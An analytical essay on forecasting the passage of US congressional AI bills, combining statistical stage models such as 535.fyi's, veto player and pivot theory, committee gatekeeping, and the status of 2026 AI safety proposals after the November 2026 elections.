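A stage model breaks enactment into steps and estimates each one separately. For a House bill that hasn't yet had a floor vote, the calculation is

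P(law) = P(floor vote) × P(passes House | floor vote) × P(Senate and president | passes House)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability applies only to bills that got through the previous steps. The steps don't have to be independent for the multiplication to work, but the conditional probabilities must be right. If a forecaster estimates the last step from all bills, instead of only those that passed the House, the answer will be far too low.

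The website 535.fyi publishes forecasts of this kind. According to its *Track record* page (2026), which does not name an operator, its models use about 935,000 snapshots of bills and 2.4 million individual votes from 2007 to 2024. One model estimates whether a bill reaches the floor. A simulation of members' votes then gives a range of possible vote counts, including shocks that can move many members in the same direction.

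H.R. 6996, the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act, is a useful example. The bill would have the Commerce Department help companies sell American AI chips, data centers and software to allies. It's not a safety bill, and it has little of what usually makes a safety bill contentious. A House committee voted 37–7 to report it on 22 April 2026. For June, 535.fyi's *H.R. 6996 — Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act* (2026) gives a 7% chance of a floor vote, a 99% chance of passing if there is one, and a 17% chance of surviving the Senate and the president after that:

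0.07 × 0.99 × 0.17 = 0.012, or about 1%.

The chance of winning the House vote barely affects this forecast. The site's vote simulation puts it at 96% instead of 99%, and using that figure still gives about 1%. Even a drop to 80% would only lower the result from 1.2% to just under 1%. But if House leaders scheduled a vote, the first factor would become 1 and the bill's chance would rise to 17%. The floor schedule is therefore more useful than counts of supporters for following this bill.

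Two other bills on the site provide context for the 7%. A House committee voted 45–0 to report the first, which concerns AI risks from foreign adversaries. The second, which isn't about AI, had already reached the House calendar.

| Bill | Floor vote | Passes if voted on | Survives afterwards | Becomes law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 6996, AI exports | 7% | 99% | 17% | 1% |
| H.R. 7058, AI risks from adversaries | 7% | 99% | 6% | under 1% |
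| H.R. 1163, Prove It Act | 38% | 97% | 27% | 10% |

The 7% forecast in 535.fyi's *H.R. 7058 — Foreign Adversary AI Risk Assessment and Diplomacy Act* (2026) is the same as that for H.R. 6996, despite the unanimous committee vote. This suggests the committee margin has little or no effect on this stage of the model. The much higher forecast in 535.fyi's *H.R. 1163 — Prove It Act* seems to come largely from the bill's place on the calendar.

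Yano and colleagues found that committees reported about 13% of House bills, and Eidelman and colleagues' comparison data for Congress show floor action on about 13% of bills (23,000 of 172,000). If only 7% of reported bills got a floor vote, fewer than 1% of all bills would have reached the floor through a committee report, and nearly all the others that reached it would have had to bypass that step. The two datasets cover different years, and the second includes the Senate, but the average reported bill must have had a much better than 7% chance of a floor vote.

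H.R. 6996 differed from the average reported bill because the committee had voted to report it but it wasn't on the calendar yet, and the Congress had only seven months left. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, which also fits a low figure. But using the Prove It Act's 38% for the first step would raise the forecast for H.R. 6996 from about 1% to 6%. The uncertainty about the first step is larger than any uncertainty the vote simulation could resolve.

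A bill that has passed one chamber may still never get a vote in the other. The AI–WISE Act had passed the House and was in the Senate's small-business committee when 535.fyi's *H.R. 5784 — AI–WISE Act* (2026) gave it, in June, a 69% chance of winning the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster but only a 12% chance of becoming law. Most of the gap is presumably the chance that the Senate never votes on the bill.

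### How good are the site's forecasts?

535.fyi had no track record when it started, and in June 2026 its page listed no resolved forecasts for any type of event. The evidence for its accuracy was a backtest, in which models trained on earlier Congresses forecast each of the five Congresses from 2015 to 2024. The site reports that its enactment forecasts had Brier scores 9–13% better than the base rate, and that stated probabilities differed from actual frequencies by at most 0.4 percentage points on average.

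The 9–13% improvement is more meaningful than the average calibration error. If nearly all bills get forecasts around 1% and nearly all of them fail, that error will be tiny even if the few forecasts near 12% are badly off. The improvement is modest, but the test was harder than the one Eidelman and colleagues used, because the models were tested on Congresses that weren't in their training data, including two in which a majority had changed.

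The live record will build up slowly and be misleading at first. The site counts a bill as a success as soon as it becomes law, but counts a bill that never gets a vote as a failure only when the Congress ends, in January 2027. Until then, the resolved enactment forecasts will include too large a share of successes. The same problem inflated the 88% pass rate among finished state bills.

### Commercial and language-model forecasts

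Companies also sell or advertise bill forecasts, usually with less detail about their methods. Nay co-founded PredictGov, which Vanderbilt University (2017) described as using hundreds of variables, including economic trends and political shifts. Nay's paper uses neither of those, so its scores don't measure the commercial version's accuracy. The FiscalNote paper describes its method thoroughly, but its model predicts floor action, and a customer might easily mistake a high score for a high chance of enactment. PolicySoup, a newer service, advertises AI-powered passage scores for both chambers of Congress. Such scores are hard to use without a list of past forecasts and each bill's outcome.

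Modern language models could improve on the older methods, partly because they interpret words in context. Word2vec gives a word the same numbers wherever it appears, while a current language model can distinguish a bill that orders a study of licensing from one that requires a license. The weak text scores from 2016 therefore do not show the limit of what a bill's wording can reveal. A language model can also use news reports about what a committee chair has promised, which are not in the bill or its list of sponsors.

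Testing a language model on old bills is difficult. If its training data includes news from 2024, it may already know what happened to a bill from 2023, and a good score would then reflect memory rather than forecasting ability. A fair test needs bills whose outcomes came after the training data ended, which for most bills in Congress means waiting up to two years.

Another approach is to simulate the legislators. *SimCongress* (D_ashe, 2026), a hobby project, modelled all 535 members of Congress using data on their votes and donors. According to a summary of the project, the simulated members passed everything when they acted purely rationally, and bills began to fail once members also looked after their own political survival. The outcome apparently depends heavily on the motives the builder assigns, so forecasters would need to test a simulation against real bills before relying on its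 probabilities.

### What the models miss

PredictGov's best-known forecast gave the Republican replacement for the Affordable Care Act, introduced in March 2017, a 15% chance of becoming law. According to Vanderbilt University's *Recent Ph.D.’s AI platform weighed 100s of variables*, the forecast didn't change over the next few days, although the model updated every 24 hours. On 24 March Republican leaders cancelled the vote because they didn't have the numbers. The bill never became law, so 15% looks reasonable. The most important gap is that the model apparently didn't pick up the negotiations that decided whether the vote went ahead.

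Statistical models rely on recorded actions, but many of the decisions that stop a bill leave no record. Eidelman and colleagues acknowledge that their effectiveness scores have this limitation, because a member whose support is essential behind the scenes may never put their name on the bill. Similarly, a model can estimate how often leaders have scheduled similar bills in the past, but its data don't show whether the majority leader recently made a private promise to schedule this one. A forecaster with good reporting on whether such a promise was made should be willing to depart substantially from the model's estimate.

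Congress has enacted no AI safety law, so a model has no successful examples to learn from. It has to rely on what AI safety bills share with other bills, such as their sponsors, committees and general vocabulary. Nay suggests that word2vec can still help with subjects on which Congress has passed little, because it places related words near each other, and gives climate change as an example. In House bills, "impacts" and "effects" were associated with enactment, and "warming" and "temperature" with failure. We may learn something from this about how to present a climate bill, but not whether Congress would accept a new kind of duty on AI developers. A major AI accident could also change lawmakers' views faster than any model trained on past Congresses would adjust.

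Changes in party control are easier to handle if the model has the right features. Yano and colleagues show that in the Republican House of 2005–2006, 16.9% of Republican bills and 5.1% of Democratic bills survived committee. After Democrats won the majority, 8.5% of Republican bills and 18.0% of Democratic bills did. A model that had learned to favor Republican bills would have failed badly after the change, but it would have been mostly right if it had learned to favor majority-party bills instead. The full model cut errors by about a quarter when tested on that first Democratic Congress, much the same as in the other two Congresses they tried. Forecasters who adjust the odds by hand should also consider which party will control the chamber when the bill comes up.

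The last gap is that these models miss provisions enacted through another bill. Nay notes that some bills fail because Congress has put their contents into other bills, especially on taxes. A model trained on those failures would treat the bills' wording as unpopular even though lawmakers adopted it. The reverse happens when Congress uses a bill to pass something else. H.R. 34 began as about 30 pages on tsunami warnings and ended as the 312-page 21st Century Cures Act, so a model would record an enactment that is almost no evidence of support for tsunami policy.

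Ten days after the site produced its 1% forecast for H.R. 6996, the bill's sponsor, Fine, drafted the same proposal as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Fine, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The House Rules Committee's rule for the debate allowed only amendments on an approved list. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists the amendments largely in alphabetical order by sponsor, and Fine's name appears beside a different proposal, on foreign gifts to military colleges. The AI export text therefore seems not to have reached the House floor this way. The House passed the defense bill in July while the Senate's version was still stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026), so the AI export proposal could still be added to the Senate's version or the final compromise.

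If Congress did enact the proposal inside the defense bill and never voted on H.R. 6996, 535.fyi would score its forecast as a correct prediction of failure. A forecaster who cares about the policy has to add the second route:

P(policy becomes law) = P(own bill) + (1 − P(own bill)) × P(another bill | own bill fails)

With a 1% chance that H.R. 6996 itself becomes law and an illustrative 5% chance that another bill carries its text into law if it fails, the text has about a 6% chance of becoming law. About five percentage points of that come from passage through another bill, which the stage model leaves out.

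## Veto players and pivotal votes

Analysts who use veto player theory start with what each actor wants and work out which bills every actor whose approval is needed would accept. This can help them identify who would stop a bill and what change would win those actors over. A statistical model can give a bill a low chance of surviving the Senate and the president without identifying either.

### Tsebelis's veto players

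*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as an individual or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo, the policy that stays in force if no bill passes. Veto players that get their power from the constitution are called institutional veto players. In the United States they are the House, the Senate and the president, and in Greece only the parliament.

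Parties can be veto players too. Tsebelis imagines a parliament of five parties, each with a fifth of the seats. If any three can combine to pass a bill, no party can block it alone, and the parliament is a single collective veto player. If parties 1, 2 and 3 form a stable coalition, each of them can block a bill, because its two partners have no majority without it. The parliament then contains three partisan veto players, and its laws are harder to change even though the constitution is the same.

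The winset is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. If it's empty, no bill can pass. Tsebelis assumes that each actor has a favourite policy and judges others by their distance from it. He pictures the House, the Senate and the president as the corners of a triangle with the status quo inside. Any move takes policy further from at least one corner, so nothing could change if each chamber were a single person. Real chambers have many members who can form different majorities, which leaves room for small changes. Tsebelis thinks this explains why President Clinton's ambitious health plan failed while smaller health measures could pass later.

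Adding a veto player can shrink the winset (the set of policies that could replace the status quo) or leave it unchanged, but can't enlarge it. Moving the veto players further apart shrinks it. The effect of a collective player's cohesion, meaning how closely its members agree, depends on the voting rule. Under simple majority rule, less cohesion makes change slightly easier because members can form more kinds of majority. Under a supermajority rule, less cohesion makes change harder because a bill's supporters need votes from members far from the centre, whose preferences are then very different from their own. The filibuster creates a supermajority requirement in the Senate, so disagreement among senators usually makes a law harder to pass.

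Some extra veto players make no difference to whether a bill passes. Suppose two actors, at 20 and 52 on a scale of strictness, must both agree to a bill, and a third at 38 gains a veto. Each actor prefers the bill if their position is on its side of the halfway point between the bill and the status quo. If the actors at 20 and 52 are both on that side, so is the one at 38. Tsebelis calls this absorption, and he proves it for any number of issues by replacing the halfway point with a dividing line or plane. A forecaster should therefore look for the actors with the most extreme positions, since one hardliner may matter more than ten moderate officials with vetoes.

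The winset also doesn't determine which of its policies becomes law. An actor that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer picks its favourite from the policies the others would accept. Tsebelis argues that in presidential systems this actor is usually the legislature, because it writes the final text and the president can only sign or veto it.

### Krehbiel's pivots

Treating each chamber as a single actor works badly for Congress, where a bill often needs more than a majority. Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) focuses on pivots, the legislators whose votes decide whether a bill reaches the majority or supermajority it needs.

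If the 100 senators are ranked from least to most willing to regulate AI, supporters of a stricter law gather votes from the most willing end. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so they need the vote of the 41st senator in the ranking, called the filibuster pivot. Overriding a veto takes 67, so they need the 34th, called the veto-override pivot. The House has its own override pivot, its 146th least willing member. An override must pass both chambers, so the less willing of the two override pivots determines whether it succeeds. The median is the member in the middle, who decides simple majority votes and, in the basic model, writes the bill.

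Supporters of a looser law gather their votes from the other end of the line, so they need the vote of a different filibuster pivot, on the strict side. When the president dislikes regulation, policies between the override pivot and the strict-side filibuster pivot can't change in either direction, and this range is called the gridlock interval.

### A worked example

On a scale of AI regulation, 0 means no rules on developers and 100 means a licensing system in which nobody may train a powerful model without the government's permission. In this invented example, the president is at 20, the override pivot at 30, the filibuster pivot at 38 and the median at 52. Each actor accepts a bill that is closer to its own position than the status quo is.

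Start from a status quo of 10. The override pivot is 20 points away from it, and so accepts anything less than 20 points away on the other side, which means anything short of 50. In general, an actor at *x* who finds the status quo *q* too weak accepts stricter laws up to

2x − q.

*Lawmaking and Roll Calls* (Clinton 2007) derives the laws that result from this rule. The median would like a law at 52, but the override pivot would rather keep the status quo because 52 is 22 points from the pivot's position. The median therefore proposes a law just short of 50. The president vetoes it because it is nearly 30 points from his position, while the status quo is only 10 points away. Two-thirds of each chamber then override the veto.

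The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

| Status quo | President (20) accepts up to | Override pivot (30) accepts up to | Filibuster pivot (38) accepts up to | Law that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 76 | 52 |
| 10 | 30 | 50 | 66 | just short of 50 |
| 20 | nothing stricter | 40 | 56 | just short of 40 |
| 28 | nothing stricter | 32 | 48 | just short of 32 |
| 30 | nothing stricter | nothing stricter | 46 | none |

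Stricter existing rules lead to a weaker new law, because a pivot who finds current policy far too weak will accept a law that goes well past their preferred policy, while a pivot who is nearly satisfied won't. Passing a modest law can therefore block a stronger one later. If Congress passed a law moving policy from 10 to 29, which this president would sign, the next law couldn't go beyond 31.

The forecast also depends heavily on where the status quo is, which isn't obvious for AI. Congress has passed no AI safety law, which suggests a status quo near 0. But the California, New York and Illinois laws stay in force if Congress does nothing, and a senator who thinks they already govern the largest developers might put the status quo at 20. Two forecasters could agree about every member of Congress and still expect different laws, at 52 if they place the status quo near 0 and just short of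 40 if they place it at 20.

The example also shows whose position has to change for the median to get 52. From a status quo of 10, neither winning over the filibuster pivot nor abolishing the filibuster would help, because that senator already accepts anything up to 66. The median gets 52 if either the override pivot moves from 30 to just past 31 or the president moves from 20 to just past 31. From a status quo of 28, a president who moved to 40 would sign a law at 52, but the filibuster pivot would keep it below 48.

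Gridlock protects strict laws as well as weak ones. If the strict-side filibuster pivot is at 64, no policy between 30 and 64 can change, so a law enacted at 50 would be safe from repeal as long as the positions stayed the same.

### Adding preemption of state law

Federal AI bills also deal with preempting state law, and a second issue can help a blocked bill pass or make a popular one fail. Suppose 45 senators want safety duties but dislike preemption, 35 want preemption but dislike duties, and 20 want both. The president agrees with the 35.

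| Bill | Senators in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duties only | 65 | Vetoed, and two votes short of an override |
| National standard only | 55 | Five votes short of ending debate |

Each half has majority support, but neither can become law alone. The obvious solution is to combine them. The 20 senators who want both will vote for the package, but with the 35 they make only 55, so at least five of the 45 must join to reach 60. Without the president's side, the package can get at most 65 votes, short of the 67 needed to override a veto. The bill therefore has to satisfy both the president and enough of the 45.

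Whether it can do so depends on how each side weighs the two issues. Say a bill contains *d* steps of duties and *p* steps of preemption. If the 45 dislike a step of preemption twice as much as they like a step of duties, they accept the bill only if *d* is more than 2*p*. If the president is their mirror image, he accepts only if *p* is more than 2*d*. Both conditions together would require

d > 2p > 4d,

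which is impossible for any bill that contains duties. The winset is empty, though 65 senators want duties and 55 want a national standard.

If the weights are reversed, so that each side likes its own goal twice as much as it dislikes the other's, a bill with one step toward each goal leaves both sides better off and passes, even though neither side has changed its mind about whether duties or preemption are good. Tsebelis's general results leave out such differences in weight because he assumes that actors weigh every issue equally. Ganghof (2003) points out in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that, without this assumption, even a large number of veto players could easily reach a deal if they cared about different things.

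The FRONTIER Act combines safety rules with a national standard. To judge whether it can pass, it's more useful to know what members have agreed to give up than to count the supporters of each part, which will not settle the question. For example, a supporter of state laws may have said which version of preemption they could accept.

### The federal pivots from January 2027

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers for the last two years of Trump's term. By 4 December they had won 260 House seats, with two races still uncalled (Lee 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). They will have 56 Senate seats, counting two independents who caucus with them (Stevenson 2026, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*). The table assumes that every member votes and that Democrats are united.

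| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House majority | 218 | 260–262 | none |
| Senate majority | 51 | 56 | none |
| Ending a filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Senate override | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| House override | 290 | 260–262 | 28–30 of 173–175 |

An override needs votes from a quarter of Senate Republicans but only about a sixth of House Republicans. If Republicans in the two chambers hold similar views on AI, a veto is harder to override in the Senate, and the 11th most willing Republican senator is the override pivot.

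Absences affect the two Senate thresholds differently. An override takes two-thirds of the senators who vote. If three Republicans stayed away, 65 votes would be enough, and Democrats would need nine Republicans instead of eleven. A senator who doesn't want to be seen voting against the president can therefore help an override by staying away. Ending debate takes three-fifths of the whole Senate, so an absence helps the filibuster.

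Winning eleven Republicans may not be much harder than winning four. Sarah Binder, who studies gridlock at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that a bill rewritten to win four Republicans might move far enough to attract a dozen or more, because few senators are near the ideological centre. In the example's terms, the pivots would be close together, perhaps at 36 and 38. Tsebelis similarly argues that a bill with enough support from both parties to pass the Senate will probably have the votes to survive a veto. There is good reason to doubt this, though, because senators who vote for an AI bill may not vote to override a president of their own party.

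Persuading the president is a shorter route, since one person has to change his mind instead of about forty. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) stresses that any AI bill must survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. Londono sees this as a chance to pass a light law. In the worked example, a light law is one between 10 and 30, which the president would sign.

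In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) predicted the day after the election that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. That bill would give supporters of state laws more on both issues and the president less, so it needs either enough votes to override a veto or a president who has changed his position substantially. Hashim argues that Trump may have done so, because he hates losing and may replace the advisers he blames, and because AI companies will soften their opposition. These are reasonable guesses, but Trump still opposed regulation in September, and if they are wrong the bill will probably fail however many Democrats support it.

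Ending the filibuster would not stop a hostile president from vetoing bills, and Binder doubts that Democrats will end it. The likelihood of a veto also means that a big House vote for an AI bill will be weak evidence that it will become law. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute told Stevenson that he expects Democrats to pass some popular proposals that they know Trump will veto, to show voters what they would do after 2028. But Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the party has to deliver AI guardrails before then. Sponsors who want a law will compromise on the text, which they have no reason to do if they want a campaign issue instead.

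### Testing the theories

Clinton tested the pivot theory and its main rival, party gatekeeping. The gatekeeping theory holds that majority-party leaders keep a bill off the floor if it would move policy away from what their party's median member wants.

His test uses the point halfway between the current policy and the one a bill would set. A bill that moves policy from 10 to 50 divides members at 30, and everyone above 30 votes for it. According to the pivot theory, the pivots should all vote the same way on every bill that passes, because any pivot who opposed it would have stopped it. The pivots should therefore end up at the same point on a scale of senators based only on those votes. Party gatekeeping implies the same about the House median and the majority party's median.

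Clinton used successful final votes in 17 Congresses for the House (1967–2000) and 11 for the Senate (1967–1989). He found a gap in every Congress. The House medians were 0.44 to 0.79 apart on a scale with a standard deviation of one, and the Senate pivots were 0.13 to 0.98 apart. He concluded that neither theory had much support.

The result is less damaging for a forecaster than it sounds, because Clinton tested whether the theories hold exactly. He also estimated the share of successful votes that divided members at a point where the pivot theory rules it out. His estimates, which he calls lower bounds, ranged from 1% in the Senate of 1977–1979 to 28% in that of 1969–1971. A forecaster who treated the pivots as an absolute barrier would therefore sometimes have been badly wrong, though most bills that passed didn't cross it. That isn't strong evidence for the theory, because the average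 successful bill in these Senates had between 67 and 79 votes, and almost any theory can explain why a bill that popular passed. Clinton notes that perfection may be an unreasonable standard and that scholars haven't agreed on a better one.

The pivot theory also implies that Congress passes fewer important laws when the gridlock interval is wide. Earlier studies found little evidence of this. Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, suspected that those studies had counted the wrong laws, since the theory is about ideological conflict and many landmark laws involve none. They separated ideological laws from non-ideological ones and found that when the interval was wider, Congress passed fewer ideological laws and more non-ideological ones. The pivot theory also explained the ideological laws better than theories of party agenda control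 did.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gray and Jenkins tested whether the interval's width is correlated with the number of laws passed, which can be true even if some bills pass that the interval should block. But Clinton had criticised this kind of test because researchers usually measure the interval from legislators' votes, which are partly a product of the lawmaking the test is meant to explain. Gray and Jenkins's finding supports the idea that pivots matter, but it doesn't show exactly where the barrier is.

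If Gray and Jenkins are right, an AI bill's chances depend partly on its type. A bill that puts duties on AI companies would change how much the government regulates business, so it is probably one of the ideological bills that a wide gridlock interval makes harder to pass. A bill that funds AI research probably isn't ideological in this sense, and it may still do well in a divided Congress.

Divided government lowers a bill's chances less than one might expect. The political scientist David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many important laws when different parties held Congress and the presidency as when one party held both. Tsebelis explains this with the filibuster, which forces the majority to win votes from the other party in either case. A forecaster shouldn't lower the odds of every bill in 2027 just because control is divided, but should lower them for bills the president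 opposes, which have included bills imposing AI safety duties.

### Objections to veto player theory

Ganghof accepts that actors use their vetoes to get what they want. But he objects that this is nearly always true, and that analysts can make almost any outcome fit if they choose the veto players afterwards. One study of pension reform found that the powerful British government had made large concessions, which the theory has trouble explaining because Britain has so few veto players. The researcher dealt with this by dividing the British executive into several players.

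Courts are harder to classify. Tsebelis argues that politicians choose judges whose policy views they know, so the judges' positions lie among the politicians' own and the absorption rule removes them. Ganghof offers German tax law as a counterexample. The parties and the Constitutional Court agree on the principle of equal taxation, but the parties also care about budgets and elections, so the court has blocked policies that the parties wanted. The dispute matters less for forecasting enactment, since an American court can strike down a law only after it is enacted. AI companies aren't veto players either, though they may well change a veto player's mind.

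Measuring what the players want is a bigger problem. Analysts can't observe preferences directly, so they infer them from behaviour and risk using a senator's vote to explain that same vote. General left-right scores may be a poor guide to a politician's position on a specific policy. In Tsebelis's own test, the most ideologically divided governments passed about one fewer labour law than single-party governments. Ganghof notes that this result is not statistically significant without four unusual governments. He also doubts that a negative result would have counted against the theory, because researchers could have blamed the crude measure of preferences.

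This objection is strong for AI safety, because there are few votes from which to estimate the positions of members of Congress. Any error in an actor's position *x* also doubles when calculating the actor's limit, 2*x* − *q*. Placing the override pivot 5 points too high therefore makes the strictest possible law look 10 points stricter than it is.

Preferences can also change all at once. After the United States cut tax rates in 1986, other countries followed, and a study found that those with more veto players cut less. Tsebelis took this as support for veto player theory. But left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand cut taxes about as much as Margaret Thatcher did, and Ganghof thinks this is most likely because finance ministers everywhere had changed their beliefs about what high rates would do. A shock that can move parties that far can also move a country's veto players closer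 together, and then their number stops mattering. A serious AI accident could bring the president and the Senate closer together in the same way.

Ganghof's last objection is that an opposition party may refuse a bill it considers slightly better than the status quo, because voters reward the government for getting things done. Tsebelis's theory assumes that an actor accepts any such improvement, on the grounds that parties have already balanced their electoral interests when they choose their policy positions. Ganghof measures an actor's willingness to compromise with a "sacrifice ratio", which compares the farthest the actor will move from its preferred policy with the distance between that policy and the status quo. In Tsebelis's theory the ratio is always 1.

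In the worked example, the override pivot is at 30 and the status quo is at 10. If defying the president would hurt the pivot enough to lower the ratio to 0.6, the pivot will accept a law at most 0.6 × 20 = 12 points away, and the strictest law that can survive a veto falls from 50 to 42. If the ratio falls to 0, the limit is 30, which is no stricter than what the president would have signed. The ratio can also rise above 1, because a Republican who wanted to break with an unpopular president might accept a law they liked somewhat less than the status quo. If Hashim is right that the election defeat will embolden Republicans against Trump, overrides will be easier than we would predict from policy positions alone.

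### From blocked bills to a probability

If we know the actors' positions, we can use the theory to tell which bills can pass. From January 2027, a bill that Trump won't sign is blocked unless 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans vote to override him. The fifth or tenth Republican senator to support such a bill changes little, but the eleventh could decide whether it becomes law. A credible report that the president would sign matters more than any one senator's support.

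None of this is a probability, because the theory takes the positions as known. A forecaster can get part of the way to one by admitting uncertainty about them. Suppose the status quo is 10 and a bill is at 45. The president at 20 will veto it. The override pivot accepts it only from a position above 27.5, the halfway point. If the forecaster thinks the pivot is equally likely to be anywhere between 15 and 35, the chance that the bill could survive a veto is

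(35 − 27.5) / 20 = 37.5%.

That is an upper limit on the chance of enactment. Even if every pivot would accept a bill, somebody still has to write it, a committee has to report it and leaders have to give it floor time before the Congress ends. If the chance of all that were 20%, the forecast would be 7.5%. These numbers are illustrative, but the chance of completing those steps is usually lower than the chance that every pivot would accept the bill, and it depends on people whom the pivot model leaves out.

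## Committees and floor leaders in Congress

A bill can have enough support at every pivot and still fail because members never get to vote on it. In 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 as part of a larger package, but the package died in the House (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). House leaders never put it to a floor vote. Committee chairs and leaders can stop a bill by leaving it off the agenda, a power political scientists call gatekeeping.

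### Where a bill can stop

A Speaker who sends a bill to two committees, as happened with the FRONTIER Act, names one as the primary committee and can set a deadline for the other. The second committee's chair often agrees to let a bill go ahead without a markup, so a second referral doesn't always add an obstacle. If each committee has a 30% chance of letting a bill through and they decide independently, the bill has a 9% chance of getting past both, but if both chairs do what the leadership wants, the chance is 30%.

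A committee's chair controls its hearings and markups, so a chair who dislikes a bill can leave it off the schedule without holding a vote or giving a reason. The Speaker and the majority leader can do the same on the House floor.

The Senate majority leader has less control. He usually decides which bill comes up next, but the Senate handles most business by unanimous consent, and a senator can place a "hold" on a bill by telling party leaders that he or she will object. The leader can go ahead anyway, but may then have to end debate twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. Each attempt involves a waiting period and up to 30 hours of further debate, so one determined senator can use up about a week of floor time. Leaders will accept that delay for a major bill but seldom for a minor one, so a hold is more likely to stop a modest, widely liked AI bill than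 a big one that the leader has made a priority.

### Why majority parties keep bills off the floor

In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that gatekeeping serves the majority party's members. In their account, members share a reputation with voters, which suffers when a law passes that most of them oppose. They therefore give the Speaker and the chairs power over the agenda and expect them to block bills that would split the party. Leaders who let such bills through risk losing their posts.

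The theory implies that leaders will block some bills that most of the House would pass. Take the earlier scale of AI regulation, from 0 for no rules to 100 for full licensing, and suppose the House median is at 40 and the majority party's median is at 25. If members can amend a bill freely on the floor, it will end up at 40. From a status quo of 20, that would take policy from 5 points away from the party's median to 15 points away, so leaders keep the bill off the floor. From a status quo of 0 they allow it, because 40 is closer to 25 than 0 is. In general, with the House median at *f* and the party median at *m*, leaders block changes to any policy between

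2m − f and f,

which here means between 10 and 40.

Now suppose an election moves the House median to 52 and gives the majority to a party whose median is at 70. The blocked range becomes 52 to 88, so leaders will no longer block a stricter law if current policy is at 20. The Democratic takeover in January 2027 could have this effect on AI bills in the House, but it does not affect the president's veto.

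The main evidence comes from "rolls", in which most of a party's members vote against a bill that passes anyway. Cox and McCubbins examined final-passage votes in the House going back to the 1870s and found that the majority party was rolled on only a few percent of votes, while rolls of the minority were many times as common. The minority's roll rate also rose as its median member moved away from the House median, as expected of a party that can't keep bills off the floor. The majority's roll rate stayed low wherever its median was.

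Krehbiel argued in *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature* (2007) that low majority roll rates don't prove that leaders block anything. The median member usually belongs to the majority party, so bills that please the median tend to please most of the majority too, even if no one controls the agenda. Clinton's test also rejected an exact version of party gatekeeping, so I would not treat the formula as a precise barrier. It's still hard to find bills that reach the House floor against the wishes of the majority's leaders, which is most of what a forecaster needs to know.

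### Ways around a gate

A discharge petition lets House members take a bill away from a committee. The committee must have had the bill for at least 30 legislative days, and 218 members, a majority of the full House, must sign. The signatures are public, so a member of the majority party who signs openly defies the leadership.

Discharge petitions rarely succeed. The Congressional Research Service counted 563 between 1931 and 2002. Only 47 (8%) got enough signatures, the House passed 19 of the bills, and two became law. Petitions have done better recently. In November 2025, one forced a vote on releasing the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein. The House passed the bill 427–1, and it became law within days. The lopsided vote suggests that many members who won't sign a petition will still vote for the bill once they have to take a public position. A petition close to 218 signatures is therefore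 strong evidence that the bill will pass the House, but a newly filed petition is almost no evidence of that.

The House routinely passes bills under suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds vote. It can use this procedure to take up a bill that no committee has reported. But the Speaker chooses which suspension motions to allow, so a bill can bypass a slow committee this way but not a Speaker who opposes it. Suspension is the natural route for an uncontroversial AI bill. A bill that overrides state laws would probably struggle to reach two-thirds.

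A senator can use Rule XIV to put a bill on the Senate calendar without sending it to committee. This is easy but achieves little by itself, since the majority leader still decides whether to call the bill up.

### The AI safety proposals of 2026

None of the main federal proposals of 2026 is known to have received a floor vote in either chamber. Most stopped at different gates.

| Proposal | Last recorded action | What it needed next |
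|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Draft released for comment, 4 June | Introduction |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Referred to two committees, 23 July; still pending in early September | A markup in Energy and Commerce |
| Ten House Science bills | Committee voted to report all ten, 25 June | Floor time from House leaders |
| Senate Commerce AI markup | Chair cancelled it before the August recess | A new date |
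| Senate duty-of-care draft | Talks at a standstill, 29 September | Agreement on a text |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Sponsors asked leaders for a vote, mid-September | Floor time from Senate leaders |

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft, would have required developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, according to Roll Call. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Licensed private auditors would have checked each company twice a year. Developers would have had 15 days to report a safety incident and 24 hours to report an imminent danger, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft would also have given a legal basis and $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department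 office that tests AI models.

The draft's two sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, were well placed to write a bill, but the decision on a markup was up to Guthrie, the chairman of Energy and Commerce. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that both sponsors sat on the relevant subcommittee but neither had a leadership role on the full committee. Only two of the draft's other four supporters were on the committee. Zweifel-Keegan also reports a rumour that Obernolte had worked with the White House on the bill's priorities. If true, that would have mattered more than several additional sponsors.

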